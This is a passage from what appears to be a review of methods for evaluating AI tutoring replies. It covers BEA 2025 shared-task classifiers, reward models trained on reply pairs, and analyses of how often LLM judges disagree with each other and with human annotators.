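| Mistake identification | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mistake location | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Providing guidance | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Actionability | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

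The middle label accounts for much of the gap between strict and lenient scores. On location, only about 8% of test replies (roughly 120) are labeled "To some extent", but they determine a third of the strict macro-F1. Merging them with "Yes" raises the best score from 0.60 to 0.84.

Guidance has the lowest score on all four measures. One reason may be that humans rated it less favorably in the test data than in the development data. They gave "Yes" or "To some extent" to 77% of the development replies but only 67% of the test replies, a much larger change than on the other dimensions. A classifier that learned from the development data how often to accept guidance would accept it too often in the test data. Kochmar and colleagues attribute the change to the difficulty of judging guidance.

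Some of the classifiers' errors may be defensible. In the conversation that teams found hardest, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and "each person gets the same number of each dessert". The student correctly works out 6, 9 and 3 per person, then objects that the numbers differ. GPT-4's reply says that the answer is correct and that the numbers did not have to match. Its human label for mistake identification is No, although it arguably corrects the student's misreading. Mistral's reply received a Yes for saying that there was a misunderstanding, but it hardly explains the misunderstanding.

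### Training against a good prompt

Roh and Bang (2025), in *bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, compared prompted GPT-4.1 with two trained versions of GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. One version was trained to output only the label, and the other to write out its reasoning first.

The second version used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same example and a fixed rule scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The rule gave a full reward for the correct label, a smaller one for confusing Yes with "To some extent", and a penalty for any other error. Roh and Bang also tried a milder penalty for confusing "To some extent" with No. With that penalty, the models learned to label most replies "To some extent" because it was the safe choice.

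The table gives strict macro-F1 on a part of the development data that Roh and Bang held back for testing.

| Dimension | Prompted GPT-4.1 | Trained on labels only | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Mistake location | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Providing guidance | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Actionability | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Training the model to reason before giving a label clearly helped with mistake location and actionability, and the team won the actionability track with this method. But it hurt mistake identification, where the reasoning version would have ranked 37th of 44 teams on the official test, while the version trained only on labels ranked 13th. Roh and Bang don't know why. They also caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its label.

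Roh and Bang's figures for GPT-4.1 make training look more valuable than it is. Park and colleagues' more elaborate GPT-4.1 system scored 0.67 on mistake identification, 0.59 on location, 0.56 on guidance and 0.57 on actionability in the official test. The test data differ, but that is unlikely to explain gains of about 25 points on the first two dimensions. Most of GPT-4.1's deficit on those two dimensions therefore seems to come from how Roh and Bang prompted it.

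The best competition entries beat this stronger system by only 1 point on location, 2 on guidance and 5 on mistake identification, but by 14 on actionability. Another team, SG, prompted the open model Gemma-3-27B to work out the correct solution before rating the reply. SG came second on guidance and fifth on location, but 36th on mistake identification and 23rd on actionability. Similarly, GPT-5's macro-F1 is close to or above that of the best entries on location and guidance, but far below it on mistake identification and actionability.

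Training may help with actionability because the model learns the annotators' conventions. Al Hannan and colleagues give an example where a student is asked for the next smallest digit after 1 in the number 3591 and chooses 9. One tutor reply explains the confusion about place value and then gives the answer, 3. The human annotators labelled it Yes for mistake identification, location and guidance, but No for actionability. A prompted judge might reasonably have lowered the guidance label instead, whereas a classifier is trained on many such cases.

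Actionability may also be easier to predict from the wording of a reply. Jain and Rengarajan (2025), in *Emergent Wisdom at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, found that replies with more question words and instructions such as "calculate" tended to receive a Yes for actionability. A simple decision-tree model they trained on cues like these reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 on actionability in their own validation data. Such a model is easy to fool because, as they note, "Do you think this is correct?" can look actionable although it mainly expresses doubt.

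The team's decision-tree model scored 0.71 on actionability and 0.66 on location in validation, much higher than the 0.57 and 0.48 its official entries scored. The comparison is rough because the official entries may have used a different part of the team's system. Still, a score on a team's own split of the data is weaker evidence than one on the official test.

### Learning from a stronger model

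Human labels are scarce, so several teams used large models to produce extra training material. Pit (2025), in *Henry at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, did this for guidance. Pit gave GPT-4o and a Claude model each reply with its human label and had them write a justification for the label. Pit selected the more specific and varied justifications and trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, to write similar ones without seeing the label. Pit then trained the model further with GRPO, rewarding it for including important words from the original justification, matching the label's positive or negative tone, and writing fluent text. Finally, Pit trained a small classification layer to turn the model's justification into a label.

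| | Pit's model, macro-F1 | Prompted GPT-4o, macro-F1 | Pit's model, accuracy | Prompted GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back development data | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Official test | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The trained model and GPT-4o both scored lower on the official test than on the development data. Macro-F1 fell by 11 points for the trained model and 7 for GPT-4o, and accuracy fell by 11 points for both. Because GPT-4o had not been trained to score tutoring, its drop indicates that the official test was harder, which explains most of the trained model's drop. The rest could mean that the trained model had learned peculiarities of the development data. Its lead over GPT-4o narrowed from 8 points to 4 in macro-F1 and stayed at 5 in accuracy.

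Al Hannan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write nine new tutor replies for each of 1,350 conversations: three good, three average and three poor. Adding these 12,150 labelled replies raised their classifier's strict macro-F1 on mistake identification from 0.62 to 0.69, but lowered it on actionability from 0.58 to 0.55. The classifier also became worse at recognising partial success in mistake identification, labelling 65% of the "To some extent" cases as Yes, up from 50%. Lenient scoring doesn't count this as an error, and the lenient macro-F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

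### LoMTL, one small model for four dimensions

Many of the strongest competition systems need a lot of computing power. *AITutor-EvalKit* reports that the team with the best average across the four dimensions used four models with 72 billion parameters each, and the second-best team used twenty with 7 billion each. The toolkit's developers built LoMTL to do the same scoring with a single 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-2b.

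LoMTL's prompt names a dimension, defines it and its three labels, and gives the conversation and the reply. Changing the dimension changes what the model scores. The developers trained it on all four dimensions together, because they are related and each has only about 2,500 labelled examples. They put equal numbers of examples from each dimension in every training batch and repeated examples with rare labels. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The whole process ran on one graphics card.

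LoMTL's average macro-F1 on the official test is 0.60, compared with 0.65 for the leading team, which used 144 times as many parameters. Unlike the competition teams, LoMTL's developers had the test labels when they reported this result, but they say they chose the model version on separate validation data. A team that needs to score thousands of replies cheaply might accept a loss of about 5 points. LoMTL still usually misses the middle label, even though its developers repeated rare examples in training.

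### Reward models trained on pairs

During training, a reward model scores both replies in a pair, and a formula converts the difference into the probability that the first reply is the better one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the first reply scores 2 points higher, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the reply labeled as better in the training data.

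Macina and colleagues built 4,521 pairs from MRBench and 3,615 from MathDial by applying a rule to existing annotations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on the 482 pairs of expert and novice replies.

| Training data | Pairs | Expert reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions against solution steps, from a set of maths problems | 22,753 | 60% |
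| MathDial | 3,615 | 77% |
| MRBench | 4,521 | 80% |
| MRBench and MathDial | about 8,100 | 84% |

The largest dataset was the least useful, probably because models can learn little more from its pairs than the difference between a question and a statement. General-purpose reward models, trained on what people like in ordinary chat, did only slightly better than chance. Macina and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each MRBench dimension and added up the results, but this did worse than prompted judges with detailed instructions. The researchers suggest that the labels for single dimensions were too few, too noisy and too unbalanced. The classifiers used a different base model, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that pairs are the better format.

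Petukhova and Kochmar tried to train a model to make finer distinctions between replies. They ranked MRBench replies by their weighted totals, which gave 2,979 training pairs. To get pairs that differ mainly in one respect, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write versions of flawed replies that improved one aspect, such as clarity or how well the reply locates the mistake, and versions of good replies that made one aspect worse. This added 11,346 pairs. Two annotators checked samples and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases.

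The test set had 414 pairs of replies from MRBench with human preferences. Petukhova and Kochmar had inferred some of these preferences from others, counting reply A as better than C if annotators preferred A to B and B to C. The best model had only 0.5 billion parameters and matched the human preference 74% of the time. It was trained on the 2,979 ranked pairs plus 833 in which Claude had improved how the reply identified and located the mistake. Adding all 11,346 synthetic pairs instead of just those 833 gave 69% agreement.

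The 74% is probably somewhat too high. It is the best result from many combinations of data and base models, apparently all compared on the same 414 pairs, and chance could move it by about 4 points either way. Two larger models trained on the same best combination reached 70%. A more cautious estimate for training on MRBench is about 70% on these pairs.

In that case, the trained models have only a small advantage over models not trained to score tutoring. RewardAnything, a general reward model that takes a written description of what to prefer, scored 68% when given two sentences about good tutoring. The three prompted models described earlier reached 67% together on 337 of these pairs. Those three date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer prompted model might do as well as the trained ones.

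The test also shows how much the 84% for Macina and colleagues' model depends on easy pairs. When Petukhova and Kochmar ran that model on both kinds of data, it chose the expert's reply in 83% of 181 expert-novice pairs but matched the human preference in only 69% of the 414 pairs, even though it may have seen some of those replies in training. Their own best model also scored 83% on the expert-novice pairs, so those pairs could not distinguish the two models.

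### New tutors, subjects and longer conversations

The competition's test set contained new conversations but the same nine tutors as the development data, and many of the labels came from the same annotators. The tutors have recognisable styles. In a separate track, teams had to identify the tutor behind each reply, and the winner reached a macro-F1 of 0.97, partly because each tutor appears only once per conversation. A classifier could therefore learn that replies in Phi-3's style are usually bad without assessing their teaching.

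In the original MRBench labels for mistake identification, Phi-3 and the human novices are the only tutors with a Yes on fewer than half of their replies. If the competition data are similar, a rough calculation suggests that a classifier that knew only the tutor's identity could beat always answering Yes by at most about 6 percentage points. The best competition entry beat it by 14, so at least some of what the classifiers learned must come from the replies themselves. However, the part that depends on style would be useless for a new tutor.

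Al Hannan and colleagues had four newer models write the next reply in conversations from the competition data, then scored the replies with their classifier and averaged the scores over the four dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 82.9%, followed by ChatGPT 5.5 Instant with 80.8%, DeepSeek V4 Flash with 80.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 74.0%. They report no human labels for these replies, so the ranking is unverified. ChatGPT and DeepSeek differ by only 0.7 points, while the classifier mislabels 37% of replies on guidance and 30% on actionability in its own test. Gemini's 100% on mistake identification is also hard to interpret, because the classifier labels most partial identifications as a full Yes.

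Macina and colleagues removed every test pair whose topic appeared in the training data, so the 84% applies to maths topics their model had not trained on. But the novice replies were often so generic that a scorer could reject them without understanding the topic.

Results from other subjects are less encouraging. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, studied replies to students' questions in online course forums. They took 300 questions from 85 university courses, had Llama-3-70B write two replies to each, and had two education graduate students score the replies on skills ranging from clearing up confusion to encouraging students to build knowledge together. They used half of the replies to develop classifiers, which were reliable for the simpler skills on replies similar to the training data but performed poorly on the more demanding skills. The classifiers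 generalised poorly to other data even for clearing up confusion, the simplest skill.

The scorers have been used on longer conversations without a direct check of their accuracy there. Conversations in the expert-novice test of Macina and colleagues average 2.8 turns, and their MathDial training pairs come only from a teacher's first three turns. They used the reward model to compare tutors in conversations averaging 5.8 turns. In these, Llama 3.2-3B's replies scored higher than the human teacher's 45% of the time, down from 64% in shorter conversations. Macina and colleagues conclude that tutoring gets harder as a conversation goes on. The reward model could also be less accurate on long conversations, although LearnLM-1.5-Pro, Google's tutoring model, rose from 64% to 66%. Human ratings of the replies in the longer conversations would show which explanation is right.

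## How far apart can two judges be on the same replies?

When they labelled guidance, GPT-5 and Prometheus 2 must have disagreed on at least 39% of tutor replies. Newer judges that scored replies against detailed checklists disagreed on only about one in eight. These rates don't show which tutor the judges favour, because two judges can favour the same tutor or different ones whether they disagree on most replies or only a few.

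### Averages, labels and rankings

Judges can disagree in three ways. One judge may be stricter and give lower scores on average. Two judges may give different labels to individual replies. They may also rank the same two tutors in opposite order (a ranking reversal).

In the invented example below, four judges decide whether each of eight replies gives useful guidance. Tutors A and B wrote four replies each.

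| Judge | Tutor A's replies | Tutor B's replies | Yes labels | Labels that differ from Judge 1 | Better tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes, Yes, Yes, No | Yes, Yes, No, No | 5 of 8 | – | A |
| Judge 2 | Yes, Yes, No, No | Yes, No, No, No | 3 of 8 | 2 | A |
| Judge 3 | No, Yes, Yes, Yes | No, No, Yes, Yes | 5 of 8 | 6 | A |
| Judge 4 | Yes, Yes, No, No | Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 5 of 8 | 2 | B |

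Judge 2 is stricter than Judge 1 but still prefers tutor A. Judge 3 has the same average as Judge 1 and prefers the same tutor, although the two judges give different labels to six of the eight replies. Judge 4 differs from Judge 1 on only two replies and has the same average, yet prefers tutor B.

Two judges can therefore give different average scores without reversing each other's rankings, and vice versa. Both require the judges to label some replies differently, but different labels don't always cause either.

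A stricter judge reverses a ranking only if it is stricter with one tutor than with the other. Suppose Judge 1 scores tutor A higher than tutor B by g points. Compared with Judge 1, Judge 2 scores A's replies a points lower on average and B's replies b points lower. Then

Judge 2's lead for A = g − (a − b).

If Judge 2 is equally strict with both tutors, a − b is zero and A's lead doesn't change. The order reverses when a − b is larger than g. A tutor with a 20-point lead will therefore stay ahead under most other judges, but one with a 1-point lead may not.

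*ExplainRoute* (2026), a study of programming tutors, reports a real case in which graders were unevenly strict but agreed on the ranking, though it compares an LLM judge with humans. Three teaching assistants and the judge scored the same 200 replies from five versions of a tutor. The assistants' scores were 0.27 points higher on average, largely because they were more lenient with one stripped-down version. Individual scores differed by 0.55 points on average, so leniency explains only part of the disagreement.

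### What published accuracies imply

The difference between two judges' accuracies against the human labels is the minimum rate at which they disagree with each other. At the accuracies reported earlier for guidance on the MRBench test set, GPT-5 matches the human label on 70 of 100 replies and Prometheus 2 on 31. Prometheus 2 can therefore match the human label on at most 31 of the 70 replies where GPT-5 does. On the other 39 or more, the two judges give different labels.

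There is also a maximum number of replies on which the two judges can differ. On mistake identification, one judge matches the human label on 67 of every 100 replies and the other on 58. These add up to 125, so both must match it on at least 25 of the same replies. They agree on those 25, so they can differ on at most 75.

The table gives both limits for each dimension, using the accuracies from *AITutor-EvalKit*. The middle column gives the estimated disagreement if the judges' errors were independent and each wrong label was equally likely.

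| Dimension | GPT-5 accuracy | Prometheus 2 accuracy | Minimum disagreement | If errors are unrelated | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 67% | 58% | 9% | 54% | 75% |
| Mistake location | 68% | 53% | 15% | 56% | 79% |
| Providing guidance | 70% | 31% | 39% | 68% | 99% |
| Actionability | 58% | 46% | 12% | 62% | 96% |

The real figures probably lie between the minimum and the middle column, because some replies are hard for any judge, so the two judges' errors overlap. Even the minimum for guidance is about 600 of the 1,547 test replies.

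Two judges whose minimum disagreement is low may still disagree on most replies. On mistake location, GPT-5 is 68% accurate and LoMTL, the small model trained on tutoring labels, is 67% accurate. They must disagree on at least 1% of replies, but could disagree on as many as 65% if they never get the same reply wrong.

When the labels are only Yes and No, average scores also give a minimum for how often two judges disagree. In the benchmark of handwritten maths by Yang and colleagues, o4-mini and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters both scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. One judge passed 80% of the replies for brevity and the other passed 93%, so they disagreed on at least 13%. Both passed 80% for supplying the key insight, but this doesn't show that they agreed, because they could have passed different replies.

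Yang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 between the two judges' scores across four tutor models. With a correlation that high, the judges would probably rank clearly different tutors in the same order. The correlation doesn't show how often they gave the same reply the same mark.

### Agreement measured directly

*TutorCaseBench*, the benchmark for students with challenging behaviours, compared three judges directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same 4,323 responses from 11 tutors. Some responses were the tutor's next reply to a student, and others were plans for several weeks of support. Each judge checked them against the same lists of suitable teaching strategies, which required 12,617 yes-or-no decisions. A response succeeded if it used at least one strategy on its list.

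Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges was 0.76 or 0.77 for the individual decisions and 0.75 or 0.76 for whether a response succeeded. In the benchmark's main results, about 46% of responses succeed. At that rate, a kappa of 0.75 means two judges disagree on roughly 12% of responses, or more than 500 of the 4,323.

The disagreements hardly changed the ranking of the 11 tutors, with Spearman correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. They could have changed it completely. If two judges disagree on 12% of each tutor's responses, and every disagreement helps one tutor and hurts the other, the gap between those tutors moves by 24 points, which is the distance between the best and worst tutors. Most of the disagreements must therefore have cancelled out or affected all tutors about equally.

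Two rankings of 11 tutors can have a correlation of 0.96 even if four pairs of neighbours swap places. Some neighbours in the benchmark are very close. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeds in 41.7% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 41.4%. A change of judge could easily reverse their order, but it is unlikely to move Llama 4 Maverick from last place, with 31.7%, to the top.

Agreement also depends on which judges a researcher compares. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models scored school science materials on 108 items. Gemini and GPT gave identical scores on 88 of them, or 81%. Claude matched Gemini on only 34 and GPT on 37, about a third each. The materials were not tutor replies. The two human raters didn't agree well either, with kappas from about 0.29 to 0.49 depending on the subject.

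### When the ranking reverses

Liu and colleagues found ranking reversals in tutoring itself. They preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for their July 2026 audit, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 1,179 tutor turns. The order on helpfulness reversed between the judges for two of the three base models, but the differences the audit detected on pedagogy had the same direction with both judges.

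A developer using one of these judges to choose the more helpful tutor could therefore have made the opposite choice with the other. The result for pedagogy is more encouraging, but it covers only differences large enough to detect, which are also the least likely to reverse between judges. The audit doesn't show whether the judges would agree on a small improvement in teaching, which is what a developer usually needs to measure when comparing two versions of the same tutor.

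Reversals can also be large and statistically clear. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 4,000 general-chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Five judges made the same comparisons, and each judge's choices produced a ranking of nine chatbots.

Nine chatbots form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 pairs in the same order as the human votes, while GPT-6 Luna did so for 21. Luna matched the votes on at most 21 of the 34 pairs that Haiku matched, so the two must have put at least 13 pairs in opposite order.

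Among the pairs with a clear winner in the human votes, Haiku and Luna both had a statistically clear winner in 14, and they chose opposite winners in 6 of those. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so Han and Kim can't tell whether that setting or the model itself caused its poor results.

Haiku ranked the systems well even though it agreed only weakly with users' votes on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.27. A single user's vote is noisy, but much of the noise cancels out over an average of about 120 votes per pair.

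A judge's general strictness seems to distort rankings less. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring with more than 110,000 judge calls, tested whether adjusting for each judge's strictness would reverse any positions on a leaderboard. It found no reversal larger than chance could explain. This fits the formula above, since every judge scored every essay, and a judge who is equally strict on all of them doesn't change their relative scores.

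### Judging whether a student has understood

Judges agree much more when they mark a student's answer. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, ran 2,250 conversations between five small open-weight tutors and a student simulated by GPT-5-mini. The student had an assigned misconception, such as applying the rule √a × √b = √(ab) to negative numbers. After up to five turns of tutoring, the student answered a new problem. Three judges then decided whether the answer showed correct understanding.

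The table shows how often each tutor's student succeeded, according to each judge. It also gives the result of exact matching, where a program looks for the correct answer in exactly the expected form.

| Tutor | Exact match | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Phi-4 | 42.4% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
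| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 79.1% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.2% | 77.8% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Average | 42.1% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 78.2% |

The judges' averages are within 6 points of each other, and their Fleiss' kappa is 0.85. Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges ranges from 0.78 to 0.93. At these success rates, two judges with a kappa of 0.78 differ on only about 7% or 8% of conversations.

All three judges rank the same three tutors at the bottom, in the same order, but they disagree about the top two. GPT-5-mini scores Qwen3.5-9B 0.8 points higher than Phi-4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both tutors lower than GPT-5-mini does, Qwen3.5-9B by 6.6 points and Phi-4 by 5.4, so Phi-4 comes first. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also puts Phi-4 first.

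This reversal means little, because the leads amount to only two to four of each tutor's 450 conversations. With samples of this size, chance alone typically produces a difference of 2 or 3 points between equally good tutors, so it is sensible to treat these two as tied.

The judges also reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps to tell the tutor which misconception the student has. Lee and colleagues gave the tutor the correct diagnosis in 530 conversations, no diagnosis in another 530, and a wrong one in 530 more.

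| Diagnosis given to the tutor | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.6% | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| None | 78.5% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Wrong | 80.8% | 74.5% | 77.9% |

GPT-5-mini scored tutors with the correct diagnosis 1.9 points lower on success than tutors with no diagnosis, while Claude and Gemini scored them 1.7 and 0.7 points higher. All three judges gave the highest score to tutors with a wrong diagnosis, which would be strange if the effect were real. None of the differences was statistically significant with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Even when judges agree on the direction of a difference, it could be due to chance, because all three scored the same conversations and any luck in those conversations affected all their scores.

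The gap between exact matching and the judges is much larger. GPT-5-mini passed 949 conversations that exact matching failed, and failed 67 that exact matching passed. The two disagreed on 1,016 conversations (45%), although their averages differ by only 39 points.

Part of this gap comes from formatting. In 222 of the 949 conversations, a more tolerant program found the right number in the student's answer. In the other 727, that program also rejected the answer, while the judge accepted a paraphrase or gave credit for the reasoning. The judge's instructions were to pass a student who grasped the concept but made an arithmetic slip, and to fail one who reached the right number through wrong reasoning. Exact matching and the judge measured different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that either applied its own standard badly.

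Exact matching also changes the ranking. It puts Qwen-2.5-7B first, whereas all three judges put it third, though the differences are again small.

Lee and colleagues checked the judges against three human annotators, who read 200 of the conversations without seeing the judges' decisions and rated the student's understanding as Yes, Partial or No. Only Yes counted as a success. Half the conversations came from a "clean" group with high quality ratings, and half from a "borderline" group with lower ones. Four judges (the three above and GPT-5.4) matched the annotators' majority on 95% to 98% of the clean conversations and 90% to 95% of the borderline ones. Exact matching agreed with the majority on only 60% of the clean conversations.

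GPT-5-mini disagreed with the majority on three clean conversations. In one, the student was learning integration by parts, which involves splitting an expression into two factors. The student applied the formula correctly but repeated the poor choice of factors that the tutoring was meant to fix. GPT-5-mini passed the answer because the student had applied the formula correctly, but the annotators failed it.

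These judges had an easier task than judges of tutor replies. Each received the problem, its correct answer, the student's misconception and the student's response, and made a yes-or-no decision about that response. Marking with an answer key leaves much less room for judgment than deciding whether a hint gives enough guidance, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how well the same models would agree on guidance or actionability.

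Even on this task, human annotators agreed only moderately, with an average kappa between them of 0.51 on clean conversations and 0.55 on borderline ones. The judges' kappas with the annotators' majority vote ranged from 0.74 to 0.91. A majority vote removes many individual errors, which helps explain why the judges matched it better than the annotators matched each other.

The human check also left out the messiest conversations. For the clean group, automatic filters removed 1,051 of the 2,250 conversations, and GPT-5.4 then selected 100 of the rest for quality. The borderline group excluded conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer or a model badly confused its role. The annotators could see the tutor's name and the quality rating, which may have influenced them. Selection by GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI's judges, since Gemini matched the annotators best in both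 groups.

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this agreement. When six models judged the five tutors in a separate test, their intraclass correlation was 0.007. This measure estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the tutors, rather than from differences between judges or noise, and a value near 0 means almost none.

The five tutors were nearly tied, with success rates that typically varied by 3 points or less under any one judge, so there was little real difference to detect. The low value therefore doesn't mean that the judges' individual decisions were unrelated. The judges differed much more than the tutors did. In conversations where the tutor received full information about the student's mistake, the average success rate was 21% under Mistral-7B and 50% under Qwen3.5-9B, so these two judges must have disagreed on at least 29%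 of the conversations.

Lee and colleagues attribute the divergence to a mismatch in the context the judges received. GPT-5.4's scores put the success rates at 26% and 33% in the two conditions of this test, compared with 81% and 79% from GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.4 scored the 2,250 main conversations with the right context, its average was 78.5%, less than 3 points below GPT-5-mini's. The context a judge receives can therefore affect its scores far more than the choice of model. Lee and colleagues report this rerun only for GPT-5.4, so the five small models might still disagree widely even when given the right context.

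## Why do judges disagree about the same reply?

Research on tutoring has documented two causes fairly well. A judge may credit a reply for sounding like good teaching even though it leaves the student nothing to do, and a rubric may be so loose that two careful raters apply it differently. Judges also differ in how generous they are, and a judge may not know enough about the problem or the student. Researchers have measured a few other biases, such as a preference for long replies, but mostly outside tutoring.

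These causes need different remedies. A better model doesn't help if the rubric allows two answers, and a judge that doesn't follow its current rubric won't improve with a clearer one. A developer who only compares judges with each other will also miss some causes, because a weakness that two judges share makes them disagree with humans but not with each other.

### Questions that the tutor answers itself

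*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tutors teach different groups of students equally well, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. In one conversation, a student trying to name the phase of water with properties between those of a liquid and a gas eventually guesses "supercritical". The tutor gives the full term, supercritical fluid, and explains it. It then asks, "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?" and immediately adds that the reason has to do with passing a critical point.

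The judge gave this reply credit for guiding the student with a question and for leaving a clear next step, but the human label was No on both. The judge's instructions explicitly denied credit for a question that the tutor answers in the same turn, so the rubric didn't cause the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues think the judge responded to the question mark and the words "Can you recall". The tutor in the fractions example similarly answered its own question, asking whether to add the denominators and then saying no.

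Three education researchers labelled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations to check the judge. The table shows how well they agreed with each other before discussing their labels, and how well the judge agreed with them. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters.

| Dimension | Between the annotators | Judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
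| Giving away the answer | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Guiding step by step | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Tone of the correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a yes-or-no label, an alpha of 0.79 means at most about 19 disagreements in 180 turns. Zhao and colleagues analyse only one conversation in detail and don't count how many of the other disagreements involve self-answered questions, so it is unclear how common the error is. The measured agreement may be somewhat too high, because the annotators appear to have refined the rubric on the same 18 conversations.

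Zhao and colleagues argue that the error doesn't distort their main results, because they compare how one tutor treats two groups of students and the judge overrates the tutor with both. That is true if the tutor answers its own questions equally often with each group. It is less safe to assume equal rates when comparing two tutors. If tutor A answers its own question in 20% of its turns and tutor B in 5%, a judge that credits all of these turns gives A an undeserved advantage of 15 percentage points.

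A developer can test for this error by taking replies that ask a good question and adding a sentence that answers it. If the judge still gives full credit for actionability, it is scoring the form of the reply. The result can't be due to missing information, because the answer is in the reply. A judge that was just lenient would also give credit to many replies that contain no question.

Comparing several judges may not reveal the problem. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which some systems wrote questions about a text and others answered them. Scores for the question writers hardly changed when the organisers switched judge or prompt, although in manual review their quality was, if anything, harder to tell apart. The organisers suggest that a judge could score the questions by checking whether they shared a topic with the text.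 Scores for the answers were less stable because the judge had to work out whether each answer fitted its question.

### Criteria that allow more than one standard

The judge and the human label also disagreed one turn earlier in the conversation about water, when the tutor asked the student to guess the name of the phase. The judge counted this as a clear next step, but the human label was No because the task only required recalling a word. Both labels fit their instructions, since the annotators' rubric required "substantive cognitive work", while the judge's prompt allowed a small task as long as the student had to do more than agree.

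The two sets of instructions also define a mistake differently. The annotators' instructions count hesitating without choosing an answer as a mistake that the tutor should address, while the judge's prompt excludes students who only express uncertainty. Agreement on recognising mistakes was still 0.94, so this conflict probably affected few turns, but any disagreement it caused could easily be misread as a failure of the model.

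Experts can reasonably disagree even with identical instructions. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hint that one educator sees as good scaffolding and another sees as giving the answer away. They distinguish labels that anyone can check, such as whether the tutor used the student's name, from labels that require interpretation. Classifying the teaching moves in tutoring dialogues requires a lot of interpretation, and for this task they cite kappas of only 0.38 to 0.58 between human experts and models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

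Judges have the most room to disagree when a criterion is worded broadly. A "helpful" reply could be one that solves the problem for the student or one that gets the student to solve it. This may be partly why two judges in the July 2026 audit ranked some tutors in opposite orders on helpfulness, though the audit doesn't establish the cause.

The middle label on MRBench, "To some extent", has a similar problem because it has no natural boundary. *BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from another team in the competition, describes the label as lying on a subjective continuum. On mistake identification, the team's classifier correctly labelled 95% of the development replies that humans had marked Yes, but only 35% (61 of 174) of those marked "To some extent". On mistake location, it mislabelled 208 replies that humans had given the middle label, and it marked 197 of them Yes.

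Some of this comes from a lack of examples, since the middle label is rare and classifiers tend to assign the more common label in uncertain cases. But LoMTL still missed most of the middle labels after extra training on rare examples, so the label's boundary is probably unclear too.

A developer can check whether a criterion is at fault by having several people label the replies on which the judge disagreed with the reference. If the people split between the same two neighbouring labels, the criterion needs a clearer boundary. If they agree with one another but not with the judge, the problem is the judge. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a small test based on this idea. Two annotators label 40 examples per task, with equal numbers from each category, and then report whether they had trouble separating only neighbouring categories or distant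 ones too.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) examined the errors of a classifier that labelled what students were trying to do in educational dialogues. In 38% of the classifier's disagreements with the human consensus, the case was ambiguous and the human coders had also disagreed with each other. The figure may differ for tutor replies, but a sizeable share of a judge's apparent errors could come from the human labels.

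Researchers often adjust the rubric until the judge agrees with them. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors of block-based programming, chose Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge because it matched human labels more closely, then revised the judge's instructions and rubric over four versions. Such revisions can remove real ambiguity, but they can also fit the wording to one small group's preferences, so another group of teachers might disagree with the final judge.

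### Lenient and harsh judges

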